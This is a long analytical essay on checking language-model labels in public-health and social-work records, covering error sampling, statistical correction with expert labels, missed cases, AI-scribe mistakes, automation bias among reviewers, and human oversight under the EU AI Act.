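When agreement is low, people should usually do more of the work themselves. On the six difficult variables, rereading all 327 disagreements and 200 of the 673 agreements would cover 527 of every 1,000 records and still leave about 60 conflicting labels unread. An agency that cares about such a variable may do better to improve the variable's definition first, or to have people code every record twice for a year. Otherwise, it can leave the variable out of the model check and rely on the random sample.

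When a circumstance is rare, the records to worry about are those that both the abstractor and the model labeled "no". Suppose abstractors coded 20 of 1,000 people as homeless, and the model answers "yes" for 12 of those 20 and for 22 others. People can easily reread all 42 records with a "yes" from either source, which leaves 958 that both labeled "no". If people reread 150 of these and find no mistakes, the count could still be missing as many as 19 homeless people, almost as many as the abstractors recorded. Lowering that limit to five would require rereading about 430 records without finding a mistake.

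Sampling by risk takes less work. The agency could search the police and coroner's files, not just the narratives, for words such as "shelter", "tent" or "living in car", and recode every matching "no" whose files contain one. It should still take a random sample of the rest, because a police officer might describe homelessness in words the search missed.

Re-checking a sample of records may not be enough when an error would be severe. One of the registry's newer variables records whether child protective services had received a report about a child victim's household before the death. An agency might decide that missing even one such report is unacceptable, and checking a sample cannot guarantee that none is missed. If there are few enough child deaths, a second person should code this variable for all of them, whatever label the model assigned.

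For the remaining variables, the agency can use an acceptance rule to decide when the ordinary rate is no longer enough. For example, if people find more than four errors in a sample of 100 agreements, they recode all the agreements on that variable for the period. According to the table above, this would happen about 5% of the time if 2% of the agreements were wrong and 98% of the time if 10% were wrong.

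The agency should write down these rates and limits, and the conditions for changing them, before it sees the results. Several good years on a variable could justify a smaller sample, because the agency can pool the results. If people find no errors in 100 agreements a year for three years, the limit on the error rate falls to 1%. The agency can pool those years only if the model, prompt and codebook stayed the same, so the sample should return to its original size after any of them changes.

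## What a wrong label costs in public health and social work

How closely people need to check a variable depends on what happens when its label is wrong. Suppose a coder overlooks a line in a police file saying that a woman told an officer she had thought of killing herself. If she has since died and the file is going into the violent-death registry, the mistake lowers the count of disclosed intent by one but doesn't affect any decision about her. If she is alive and a social worker relies on the coded file, she may not get help.

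When coded records are used for statistics, single errors matter little, but errors that follow a pattern can send prevention money and training to the wrong places. An agency can consider dropping a human check on these records once it can measure the model's errors and correct the totals for them. Accurate totals don't help in casework, where the agency needs to know how many people at risk the model misses in files like its own, and someone has to be able to trace each entry back to what a person said or did.

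### How label errors change a finding

Errors that vary between places distort comparisons, just as errors that vary between years distort trends. If a model missed half of the evictions in rural counties and hardly any in cities, a state might train housing officers in the wrong places. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a clinical example. When researchers use a model to find side effects in patient records, a comparison of treated and untreated patients will be biased unless the model's error rate is the same for both groups. Because models make different errors, the result can also depend on which model the researchers chose.

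Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) measured how often using a model's labels instead of human labels changes a study's conclusion. They used 37 social science labeling tasks, such as classifying party manifesto sentences as economically left-wing or right-wing. For each task, they split the texts into two groups in many ways, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, which gave 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 models under several prompts, using 13 million model labels in all.

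A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The largest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest 50%. Hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally in these figures, so they are not the share of published findings that are wrong. Someone who answered "no difference" half the time and otherwise guessed a direction would be wrong 62.5% of the time on the same measure, so the smallest models were not much better than guessing.

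Most of the errors were missed differences. Even when the models got the direction and significance right, the size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average. With an error of 41%, a real gap of 10 percentage points between two counties would appear as about 6 or 14 points. An agency dividing up a budget may care more about the size of the gap than about its statistical significance, which can disappear after a small change in the data. Baumann and colleagues found error rates close to 70% for results near the significance threshold.

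The researchers found no link between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because agreement varied little between tasks. The researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and the remaining labels matched perfectly on most tasks with a known agreement score.

The models are also old (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma and GPT-4o), and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. In a small test of a related job, preparing survey variables for analysis, *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) reran three simple analyses on data prepared by its best and worst models. Data from the best, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced all six correct regression coefficients exactly. Data from the worst, Ministral 3 14B, looked plausible and the model's scripts ran without warnings, but a cell-by-cell comparison with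 the correct data revealed errors.

Someone who wants a particular result can also search for it by trying different models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and hide 98% of the real differences, by choosing among the models and prompts in the study. An agency should therefore choose its model and prompt before it compares any groups.

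### Correcting a total with expert labels

A random sample of expert labels can correct an estimate based on a model's labels. In an invented example, a state has 2,000 suicides, and a model labels 160 of them, or 8%, as following an eviction. An expert then reads the full files for 200 of the 2,000 deaths, drawn at random, without seeing the model's labels.

| | Expert yes | Expert no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
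| Model yes | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Model no | 9 | 177 | 186 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model missed nine evictions and wrongly reported three. Its count for the sample is therefore six too low, which is 3% of 200. The corrected estimate is

model's rate in all records + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

or 8% + 3% = 11%, which is 220 deaths. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. *LUCID* (2026) sets out the version for regressions, which applies the same kind of correction inside the equation that the regression solves.

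The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points. The expert's labels alone would give an estimate of 10% with a margin of 3.9 points, and the expert would have to read about 290 files instead of 200 to match the corrected estimate's precision. The method also works with a poor model, because the random sample measures the model's errors, but the estimate is less precise.

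Across the state, these figures imply about 90 missed evictions and 30 false ones. The expert has found 12 of these 120 errors. The correction adds 60 deaths to the total, but the other 108 wrong labels are still in the data, and nobody knows which they are.

Design-based supervised learning, a closely related method, makes this easy to see. It gives every record an adjusted value. For records the expert didn't read, the value in the simplest version is just the model's label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the others, it is

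model label + (expert label − model label) / π

where π is the record's chance of being sampled, here 0.1. An eviction that the model missed gets a value of 10, and one that it wrongly reported gets −9. The values add up to 220, the right estimate for the state, but a value of 10 evictions or −9 evictions is meaningless as a description of one person's life.

Researchers can compare groups by putting the adjusted values into a regression on county, age or race. Adding the statewide 3 points to every county's rate would not work, since the model may miss more evictions in some counties than in others. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) similarly found that, for models that label online conversations, correcting for measured error rates did not repair errors that followed the pattern under study. It recommends checking the model on a sample stratified by that pattern. For a registry, this would mean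 having an expert label some records from every group the registry reports on. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) goes further and assigns more of the human labeling to the groups on which the model is least reliable.

The expert labels may be wrong too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) covers the common case where ordinary coders label a random sample and an adjudicator settles only part of it. The method uses the adjudicator's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative. As in the mixed re-checking scheme, the adjudicator must also review some records on which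 the coders agreed.

Small samples give very rough estimates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference in simulations with 50 checked items, the number a state with 1,000 deaths would recode under the 5% rule. The estimates were close to unbiased, but the 95% intervals averaged 19 to 43 percentage points wide. An agency that might add expert labels until the interval looks narrow enough would need a method designed for that. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that ordinary intervals are generally no longer reliable when the decision to stop depends on the results.

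Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections of this kind. They found false differences about 10% of the time with 100 human labels alone, and 30% to 40% of the time when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning reduced false differences to the expected rate, but methods like it missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. If a corrected comparison shows no significant difference between two counties, a real one may still exist, so the state shouldn't cut one county's funding on that basis.

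### Groups with less in their files

An expert can correct the model only with the evidence in the files. Cochran and colleagues report that abstractors coded a mental health problem for 44.4% of suicides in 2020 and 2021. Psychological autopsies, in which researchers reconstruct a person's state of mind from interviews and records, find a mental health or substance use disorder in more than 87%. The registry codes alcohol and drug problems separately, and 27.5% of the people had one. Even if no one had both codes, the two together would cover only 72%.

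Part of the gap comes from the codebook, which requires evidence of a diagnosis or treatment. People who never saw a doctor about their depression will usually have neither. Groups with less access to care may therefore appear to have fewer mental health problems than they do, however carefully abstractors and models apply the rule. Abstractors coded a mental health problem for 47.5% of people aged 45 to 64 but 35.9% of those aged 65 and over, and part of that difference may be that older people are diagnosed less often.

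*Circumstances Preceding Firearm Suicide Deaths in a Large Sample of Hispanic/Latino Adults* (Abraham, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that registry narratives also differ in length and detail by race and ethnicity. In the paper's own sample of 1,170 narratives, 26.4% mentioned a mental health condition, well below the 44.4% for all suicides. But the sample covers only firearm deaths and is mostly male, so some of the difference is probably real.

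Suppose that 40% of the people who died in each of two groups had a mental health problem, but the problem is recorded in the files of 80% of those people in one group and 60% in the other. Perfect coding of the files would give rates of 32% and 24%. The abstractor, the model and an expert reading the same files would agree on those rates, and a state that used them to divide its mental health funding between the groups would give the second group too little. Expert labels can't correct this error unless the expert has other evidence, such as the health records that Carlson and colleagues linked to the registry in Oregon.

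Researchers often test models for bias by changing a person's sex or race in a text and running the model again. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, did this with police narratives and found little effect beyond chance. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people in London and had models summarize both versions. Llama 3 summarized men's and women's records alike, but Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's.

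These tests are worth running, since two models of similar age gave such different results. But the tests keep the rest of the text the same, so they can't detect a problem in the text itself. If officers write less about one group, a model that ignores race will still miss more in that group's files.

### Missed cases in police, coroners' and child welfare files

Recent studies of models that read such files report good results, but they provide much better evidence about the cases the models found than about the cases they missed, which matter most in casework.

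Relins and colleagues had language models label Boston police narratives as positive, inconclusive or negative for each of four vulnerabilities: mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The models agreed well with human coders on narratives that showed no vulnerability, especially when a model gave the same or nearly the same answer on repeated runs. The researchers suggest that models screen most narratives and people read the ambiguous ones.

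That could greatly improve counting. Relins and colleagues cite a review of North American studies in which estimates of the share of police calls involving people with mental disorders ranged from 1%, based on dispatchers' codes, to 9%, based on fieldworkers' observations. The same approach is less safe for deciding who needs a visit, because a unanimous negative may be a consistent mistake. The human coders were not experts either and may have overlooked the same subtle signs.

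Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, used GPT-4.1 to search 4,730 reports that coroners in England and Wales had written about avoidable dangers. The model found 73 reports on child suicides in about five and a half minutes. Of these, 62 fell within the shorter period covered by an earlier manual review, in which the Office for National Statistics had found 37. Much of the gain probably came from reading every report, since the manual review had relied on the website's category tags, which about 70% of reports lack.

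Three psychiatrists, who did not know the model's answers, then read all 73 reports it had selected and 73 drawn at random from the rest. Their agreed labels matched the model's 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. This is strong evidence that the model's selections were mostly right, but the psychiatrists read only 73 of the 4,657 reports it had rejected. Each of those 73 represents about 64 rejected reports, so a single missed child suicide among them would suggest roughly 64 in the whole archive, almost as many as the model found. Even if the sample contained no misses, the rule of three would allow for up to about 190 in the archive.

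In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss:20b, a model small enough for an agency to run on its own machines, on child welfare investigations in a Midwestern state. For each of seven types of substance, a reviewer checked 100 cases that the model had labeled as involving that substance. The model was right every time for alcohol and opioids, 99% of the time for cannabis and stimulants, and 92% of the time for sedatives, but only 56% of the time for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. It labeled one family's file as involving inhalants because of tubes used for "inhaling or snorting drugs", although the drugs were cocaine and heroin.

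To look for missed cases, the researchers took 100 records in which the model had found no substance problem and searched them for drug-related keywords before the human review. The sample was small, and a keyword search can miss the same indirect wording that a model does.

Another of their results suggests that the model misses cases. When they ran it twice on about 15,000 records, its answer on stimulants changed in 7.9% of them, or nearly 1,200. If 99% of its "yes" answers are right, then in most of those records one of the runs must have missed a real mention of stimulants. Such a model could still be good enough to track stimulant use across a state, especially with a correction from expert labels. But a caseworker should not take its "no" as evidence that a parent doesn't use methamphetamine.

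Models also tend to have trouble with the cases where a worker would most want help. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used Llama 3.1 to follow families' progress in a Canadian child welfare agency's notes. The model could help flag progress toward set goals, but it failed to detect developments that took social work training to recognize. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on descriptions based on 180 people's own experiences. Both models were generally accurate, but had more trouble detecting suicidality than partner violence or substance misuse. Current models may do better on both tasks, but an agency would have to test them on its own difficult cases to find out.

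### Errors in AI-written notes

So far, people have written the original notes, however incomplete. But many social workers now use AI tools that record, transcribe and sometimes summarize conversations. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Imogen Parker, 2026) describes a study of how 17 local authorities use these tools, conducted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization. Most of the social workers interviewed liked the tools and said that they saved time. But interviewees had also caught serious mistakes, from gibberish around names to false reports that someone had expressed suicidal thoughts. The time they spent checking each document ranged from a few minutes to hours.

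The interviews can't show how common these errors are, because social workers could report only the ones they noticed. Health records have similar problems. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found AI scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-seven such tools are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device.

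A second reader will not catch an invented statement if the only evidence is the note that contains it. To find the error, someone has to check the recording or ask a person who was in the room.

*Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. If a council cites a parent's suicidal thoughts in care proceedings and the parent denies mentioning any, the court has no recording to check if the audio has been deleted. Lefley adds that a parent could also falsely dispute an accurate note, since there would be no recording to confirm it. An agency that uses these tools in casework should keep the audio for as long as someone might need to challenge the record.

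Summaries raise a similar problem even when the original documents survive. Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the service's caseworkers now receive AI-written summaries with all referrals, about 1,200 a month, and that the service has published no figure for their accuracy. Caseworkers read the summary first, and the coding studies of the 1960s and 1970s suggest that people who see an earlier answer tend to leave its errors in place. A fair test would compare their decisions with those of caseworkers who judge the same referrals without the summary.

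### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

An accuracy figure counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. An agency can weight them by putting a cost on each and comparing the totals:

total cost = staff time + (missed cases × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

In an invented example, a first worker at a child welfare office has coded 1,000 files as showing no violence at home, but 30 of them contain evidence of it. The office can have either a second person, who takes an hour per file, or a model read all the files. Either way, a worker spends two hours following up each flagged file.

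| | Second person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 24 | 21 |
| Real cases missed | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 10 | 97 |
| Hours spent reading | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hours spent following up | 68 | 236 |
| Total staff hours | 1,068 | 236 |

The second person takes 832 more hours than the model and finds three more cases. That is about 277 hours, or seven weeks of one worker's time, for each extra case. If the labels are used only for a yearly count, finding one more case doesn't justify that much time, and the office should use the model and correct the total with a sample of expert labels. If each label decides whether anyone visits a child, many people would consider seven weeks a reasonable amount of time to spend finding one more child in danger.

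False alarms also affect families, and Moon and colleagues' partner agency was concerned that unnecessary involvement is intrusive and stressful for them. If the office counts that burden as equal to eight hours of staff time per false alarm, the model's 97 false alarms add the equivalent of 776 hours, and the hours per extra case found by the second person fall to about 45.

The calculation depends heavily on how many cases the model misses, which is hard to measure. Finding 21 of 30 cases is a rate of 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. At 85%, the model would miss fewer cases than the second person. At 50%, it would miss 15, and even without counting the burden on families, the second person would need only 94 hours for each extra case found. To measure a rate of 70% to within 5 percentage points, the office would need about 320 files with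 confirmed evidence of violence. If 30 in every 1,000 files contain such evidence, people would have to search more than 10,000 files to find that many.

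## What domain experts must keep doing

In the child welfare example, each false alarm counted as eight hours of burden on a family. No dataset contains that figure, so someone who knows what an unnecessary visit does to a family has to choose it and defend the choice. Agreement figures also depend on many earlier judgments like this one, about whether the variable is worth recording, whether its definition is clear, and which answers are right.

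Domain experts do some of this work only because they read difficult files better than models do, and better models may take it over. The rest involves questions that have no right answer until someone with the authority to settle them does so.

### Deciding what a variable means

Ranjit and colleagues looked for contact with lawyers, which the registry doesn't code. Suicide prevention experts suspected that people in crisis often deal with professionals outside health care, who could learn to notice warning signs. In a survey the paper cites, 40% of attorneys had lost a client to suicide and 65% had never received suicide prevention training. Even if a model had matched abstractors perfectly on every existing variable, that would not have shown that contact with lawyers was worth looking for.

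The expert also had to decide what counts as contact. The codebook the researchers wrote by hand treats a divorce as a sign that the person had dealt with a lawyer. A second codebook, produced with a model's help in the same project, excludes a "nasty divorce" that ended two years before the death, because current contact was unlikely. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a lawyer could have noticed the person's distress near the end, but not if it is to count everyone who had ever dealt with a lawyer. People and models could apply either rule consistently, so high agreement would not show which one to use.

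Domain experts must also settle vague rules for existing variables. If abstractors and a model differ on whether to code "distraught" as depressed, experts have to clarify the rule and decide whether to recode older records. Otherwise, a change in the rule's wording may look like a change in how people died.

### An expert corrects the model's codebook

The second codebook came from an experiment in which an expert corrected a model's labels and the model rewrote the instructions. It worked as follows:

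1. The expert labeled 60 narratives for tracking progress, 20 for each possible answer. Contact with a lawyer could be explicit (the narrative mentions one), implicit (the narrative describes something like a custody case) or absent.
2. The model, Llama-3-70B, started with one-line definitions of the three answers. It labeled five narratives and gave its reasoning. To avoid repetition, the software chose narratives unlike those already used, after a search for "lawyer" and "attorney" had enriched the pool.
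3. The expert checked the five answers. For each wrong one, the expert supplied the correct label and explained it.
4. The model rewrote the codebook to include those explanations, then labeled the next five narratives.

The expert completed 30 rounds, but the codebook was at its best after 25. By then, the expert had spent 3.5 hours and checked 125 narratives.

The manual codebook took about four weeks. The expert and two trained graduate students each coded 150 narratives over two weeks, then met for two hours to settle their differences. They repeated this with two more sets of 100, spending about a week on each set and an hour on each discussion.

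The three then used the manual codebook to label 634 other narratives, with high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88). The table shows how well three models matched those labels. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers, so the 157 narratives with some contact affect it more than the 477 without any.

| Instructions given to the model | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-14B |
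|---|---|---|---|
| No codebook | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Codebook from the expert's corrections | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Codebook written by hand | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The two codebooks worked about equally well. The corrected codebook led by 0.02 with Llama-3-70B, a difference that could come from around ten narratives, and the manual codebook was slightly ahead with the other two models. This is still a good result for the corrected codebook, because the test labels followed the manual one.

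The expert saved time, but less than "3.5 hours against four weeks" suggests, because that compares working hours with calendar time. If the expert read at the same speed in both versions, about 1.7 minutes per narrative, reading 350 narratives and attending four hours of meetings would have taken about 14 hours, four times as long as the corrections. The 14 hours exclude the two students' time, and the 3.5 hours exclude the 60 narratives in step 1, which are not among the 125. If the expert had already worked on the manual codebook, that experience would also have made the corrections faster.

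Making the 634 test labels took three months, which was most of the human effort, and the new method does not shorten that work. Without those labels, nobody would know whether the 3.5-hour codebook was any good. The experiment therefore supports moving experts' time from drafting instructions to correcting mistakes and making reference labels, but it doesn't support removing experts, because every correction came from an expert.

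### What the new variable found

With the corrected codebook, Llama-3-70B found evidence of contact with legal professionals in 12.7% of 756,645 narratives, or about 96,000. (A caption in the paper instead gives 10.4% of 270,000 narratives.) Only 0.53% of narratives mentioned a lawyer explicitly. In another 12.16%, the model inferred contact from events such as a pending divorce or trial.

An expert should examine this 12.7% figure before anyone builds a training program on it. If the model wrongly found contact in 5% of the narratives that had none, those mistakes would account for more than 4 of the 12.7 points. The figure is also a share of narratives, not people. Most of the deaths have two narratives, so if the model labeled each narrative separately, the share of people with some contact could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%, even if every label is right.

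Models have also often struggled with implicit evidence. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 repeat 27 labeling tasks from published social science studies. Its median accuracy was 85%, but on nine tasks it missed more than half of the true cases, or more than half of its positive labels were wrong, or both. It did worse on tasks that required cultural knowledge or inferences about a conversation. F1 was 0.26 on one task and 0.81 on another from the same dataset, so success on one variable did not reliably predict success on the next. Current models would probably do better, but an agency still needs expert labels for each variable to find out.

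### The same method without an expert

In a simulation with no human participants, Ranjit and colleagues had the model write codebooks for 12 existing variables, and agreement with abstractors rose by five percentage points. The researchers used abstractors' earlier labels as the correct answers and the model's own reasoning in place of the expert's explanations. To avoid faulty explanations, they used only narratives on which the model had already matched the abstractor.

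The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment with the expert. Some of the gain may come from imitating abstractors, and the simulation leaves out the cases where an explanation would help most.

Some of the codebooks also changed what the variable meant. The official variable for childhood abuse covers abuse or neglect that the victim suffered as a child. Under the model's version, the coder would also answer yes if the report suggested an abusive relationship in adulthood, such as a history of domestic calls or restraining orders. A later line contradicted this instruction by ruling out inferring childhood abuse from domestic disputes in adulthood.

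The official rule counts a civil legal problem only if it appears to have contributed to the death. The model's version dropped this requirement. A state that adopted the model's version would record more legal problems and might conclude that lawsuits had become a more common cause of suicide. An expert could spot this change by reading the codebook, but someone who looked only at the agreement rate would see an improvement.

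### When the model should not answer

Models can be bad at recognizing when a file doesn't contain enough evidence for an answer. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several models on news reports for the Global Terrorism Database, which records details such as the number of people killed. When the reports did not give a detail, the correct answer was "not available". Most of the models gave that answer in only about a quarter of such cases and invented a value in the rest. When they did answer "not available", they were wrong about half the time.

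In the violent-death registry, a made-up "no" would be even harder to notice, because many fields use the same code for "no" and "unknown".

Someone has to decide how much doubt is too much. If p is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, C is the cost of a wrong label and r is the cost of having a person read the file, then the model should pass the file to a person when

p × C > r

In an invented example, a person takes half an hour to read a file. If the label is only for a yearly count, the agency might count an error as equal to two hours of staff time, and the model should refer a file to a person whenever the model's chance of error is above 25%. If a wrong "no" could leave a child in danger, the agency might count that error as equal to 200 hours. The limit then falls to 0.25%, and people will probably have to read most of the files.

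The calculation assumes that the person gets the answer right and that the agency knows p. The agency can estimate p by grouping the model's answers by stated confidence and comparing each group with expert labels. Asking the model the same question repeatedly won't reveal p, because a model can be consistently wrong. C is a judgment about harm, so people who know the work and its consequences should set it.

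### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Agencies often promise that a person will review all of the model's output, but this review is a weak check if the reviewer tends to accept the model's answers, a problem known as automation bias.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, workers labeled 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York City, using 20 themes. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Only some groups saw a model's suggestions.

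Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When people could see GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would have moved that theme from the rarest personal reason for a vaccine decision to a tie for second place.

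The reviewers felt more confident with GPT-4's suggestions but worked no faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with the suggestions and 54 seconds without, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

These results matter most for reference labels. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, though the model had not changed. An agency that has experts correct a model's answers and then uses the corrected answers to test that model will overestimate its accuracy.

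The workers were not experts, and the themes left room for interpretation, so some suggestions may have been improvements. Trained staff seem to be more selective. In the terrorism database study, Gu and colleagues had experts code nine variables for 212 sets of news reports, with and without a model's suggestions. The experts worked 25% faster with the suggestions and accepted about 60% of them. The acceptance rate ranged from 92% for the country to 40% for the exact location.

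Experts who had not seen the model's values agreed with them more than 55% of the time, so experts would probably have reached most of the accepted suggestions on their own. Gu and colleagues also found that experts agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions. They take this as a sign that the suggestions helped, and they may be right, but agreement would also rise if several experts accepted the same wrong value.

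Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers planted far more errors than a good tool would make, but rare errors may be harder to catch because reviewers stop expecting them.

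Showing the reviewer the model's reasoning does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. The paper adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, so reviewers may be more likely to defer to the model on long police files.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following software's bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A reviewer who opens only the records that a model flags can make the second mistake on any record the model doesn't flag.

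*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports a randomized trial in ordinary practice in which some physicians had a chatbot's help with their consultations. The researchers could not distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians who worked without it, which suggests that the physicians with the chatbot were not copying its output. The test is limited because similar notes can still contain different mistakes. The physicians could also question and examine the patient themselves. An expert has a similar advantage when coding the source file before seeing the model's label, but not when shown only a suggested label and an "approve" button.

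The codebook experiment falls short of this standard because the expert saw the model's answer before correcting it. The expert may therefore have accepted some doubtful readings, which would then have become part of the codebook. The researchers could check for this using the separately labeled test set.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

If a model takes over most second readings, abstractors get less practice at them. The evidence that this erodes skill is weaker than the evidence of automation bias. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that describes loss of skill as a gradual, long-term risk rather than a direct result of using AI. Most of the physicians interviewed for the paper did not fear losing their clinical autonomy. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop generating their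 own diagnoses, but this warning is based partly on opinion pieces and surveys.

An agency can check whether its abstractors are losing skill with little extra work. The random sample that people recode from the source files also gives them practice, especially if every abstractor takes a turn. Once a year, each abstractor could also work without the model's help to code a few dozen files that already have expert reference labels. A fall in accuracy over several years would be a reason to return some routine work to people.

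New staff need this practice more than experienced staff do. An abstractor who has only reviewed a model's answers may have trouble recognizing when the model misapplies a rule, and the agency will eventually need that person to settle disputes.

### The case for using experts less

Experts can be wrong, and models sometimes read at least as well as they do. When Liu and colleagues ran a blind comparison of codes for teachers' messages, the expert preferred the models' codes to trained people's about half the time. Experts are also slow and scarce. GPT-4 labeled about 75,000 texts for Pangakis and Wolken for less than $500, while the expert and two annotators in the registry study needed three months to label 634.

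Reading these files can also harm people. Ranjit and colleagues held debriefings every two weeks and told annotators to stop if they felt even a slight urge to. The codebook experiment cut the distressing narratives the expert had to read from 350 to 125, which is a benefit whatever the effect on accuracy. An agency that makes experts read hundreds of clear cases just so it can say a human was involved wastes their time and causes them needless distress.

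These are good reasons to let models handle clear cases, search for rare ones and draft codebooks. As models improve, they may also read implicit evidence better than most experts do. An agency could then give experts less of that work, but it would first need to confirm the model's performance against blind expert labels. Experts would still have to decide what each code covers, such as whether an old divorce should count as contact with a lawyer.

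### Who answers for the result

If a registry reports a false fall in evictions, or a parent disputes an entry in a case file, someone has to explain the label and be able to correct it. That person needs access to the source files, enough knowledge to judge the evidence, and the authority to overrule or switch off the model. Responsibility alone is not enough. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German general practice trainees interviewed said clinical decisions remained the physician's responsibility, yet three described cases where a model's output had nearly swayed them.

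The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak safeguard, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An agency could satisfy much of the wording with a training session and an override button, and its reviewers might still approve almost everything.

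The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as deciding who receives public benefits. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late.

Whether a model that checks records is high-risk depends on what the records are for. In a European Commission example, a system that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefits is high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision. Coding past deaths for statistics is much further from the listed high-risk uses. The law firm Freshfields notes that turning unstructured data into structured data can count as a "narrow procedural task", which is one ground for exemption.

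Another ground for exemption, described on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, is close to the peer validator's role. It covers a system that detects deviations from earlier decision patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". A model that flags disagreements for a person to settle might qualify, but one that overwrites labels would not. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, which could exclude a model that assesses living clients' health, finances or behavior.

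The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that requiring human involvement does not in itself make a system low-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer.

The most important rule for the U.S. violent-death registry is CDC's 5% recoding requirement. A state can add a model's check to its records under this rule, but the rule calls for multiple abstractors, so the state should get CDC's agreement before giving the 5% sample to a model.

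## Pressure to cut human review, and what happened where it was cut

A state that asks CDC whether a model can take over its 5% sample will probably be asking because it is short of staff. Recoding is easy to postpone because the data look the same without it, whereas a new case that an abstractor hasn't finished leaves a visible gap in the registry.

Other fields, including breast screening, have faced the same choice. A randomized trial of more than 100,000 women tested software that replaced most second readings by radiologists, with good results. Records work lacks much of what made that trial convincing, though agencies could build some of it.

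### Staff, money and deadlines

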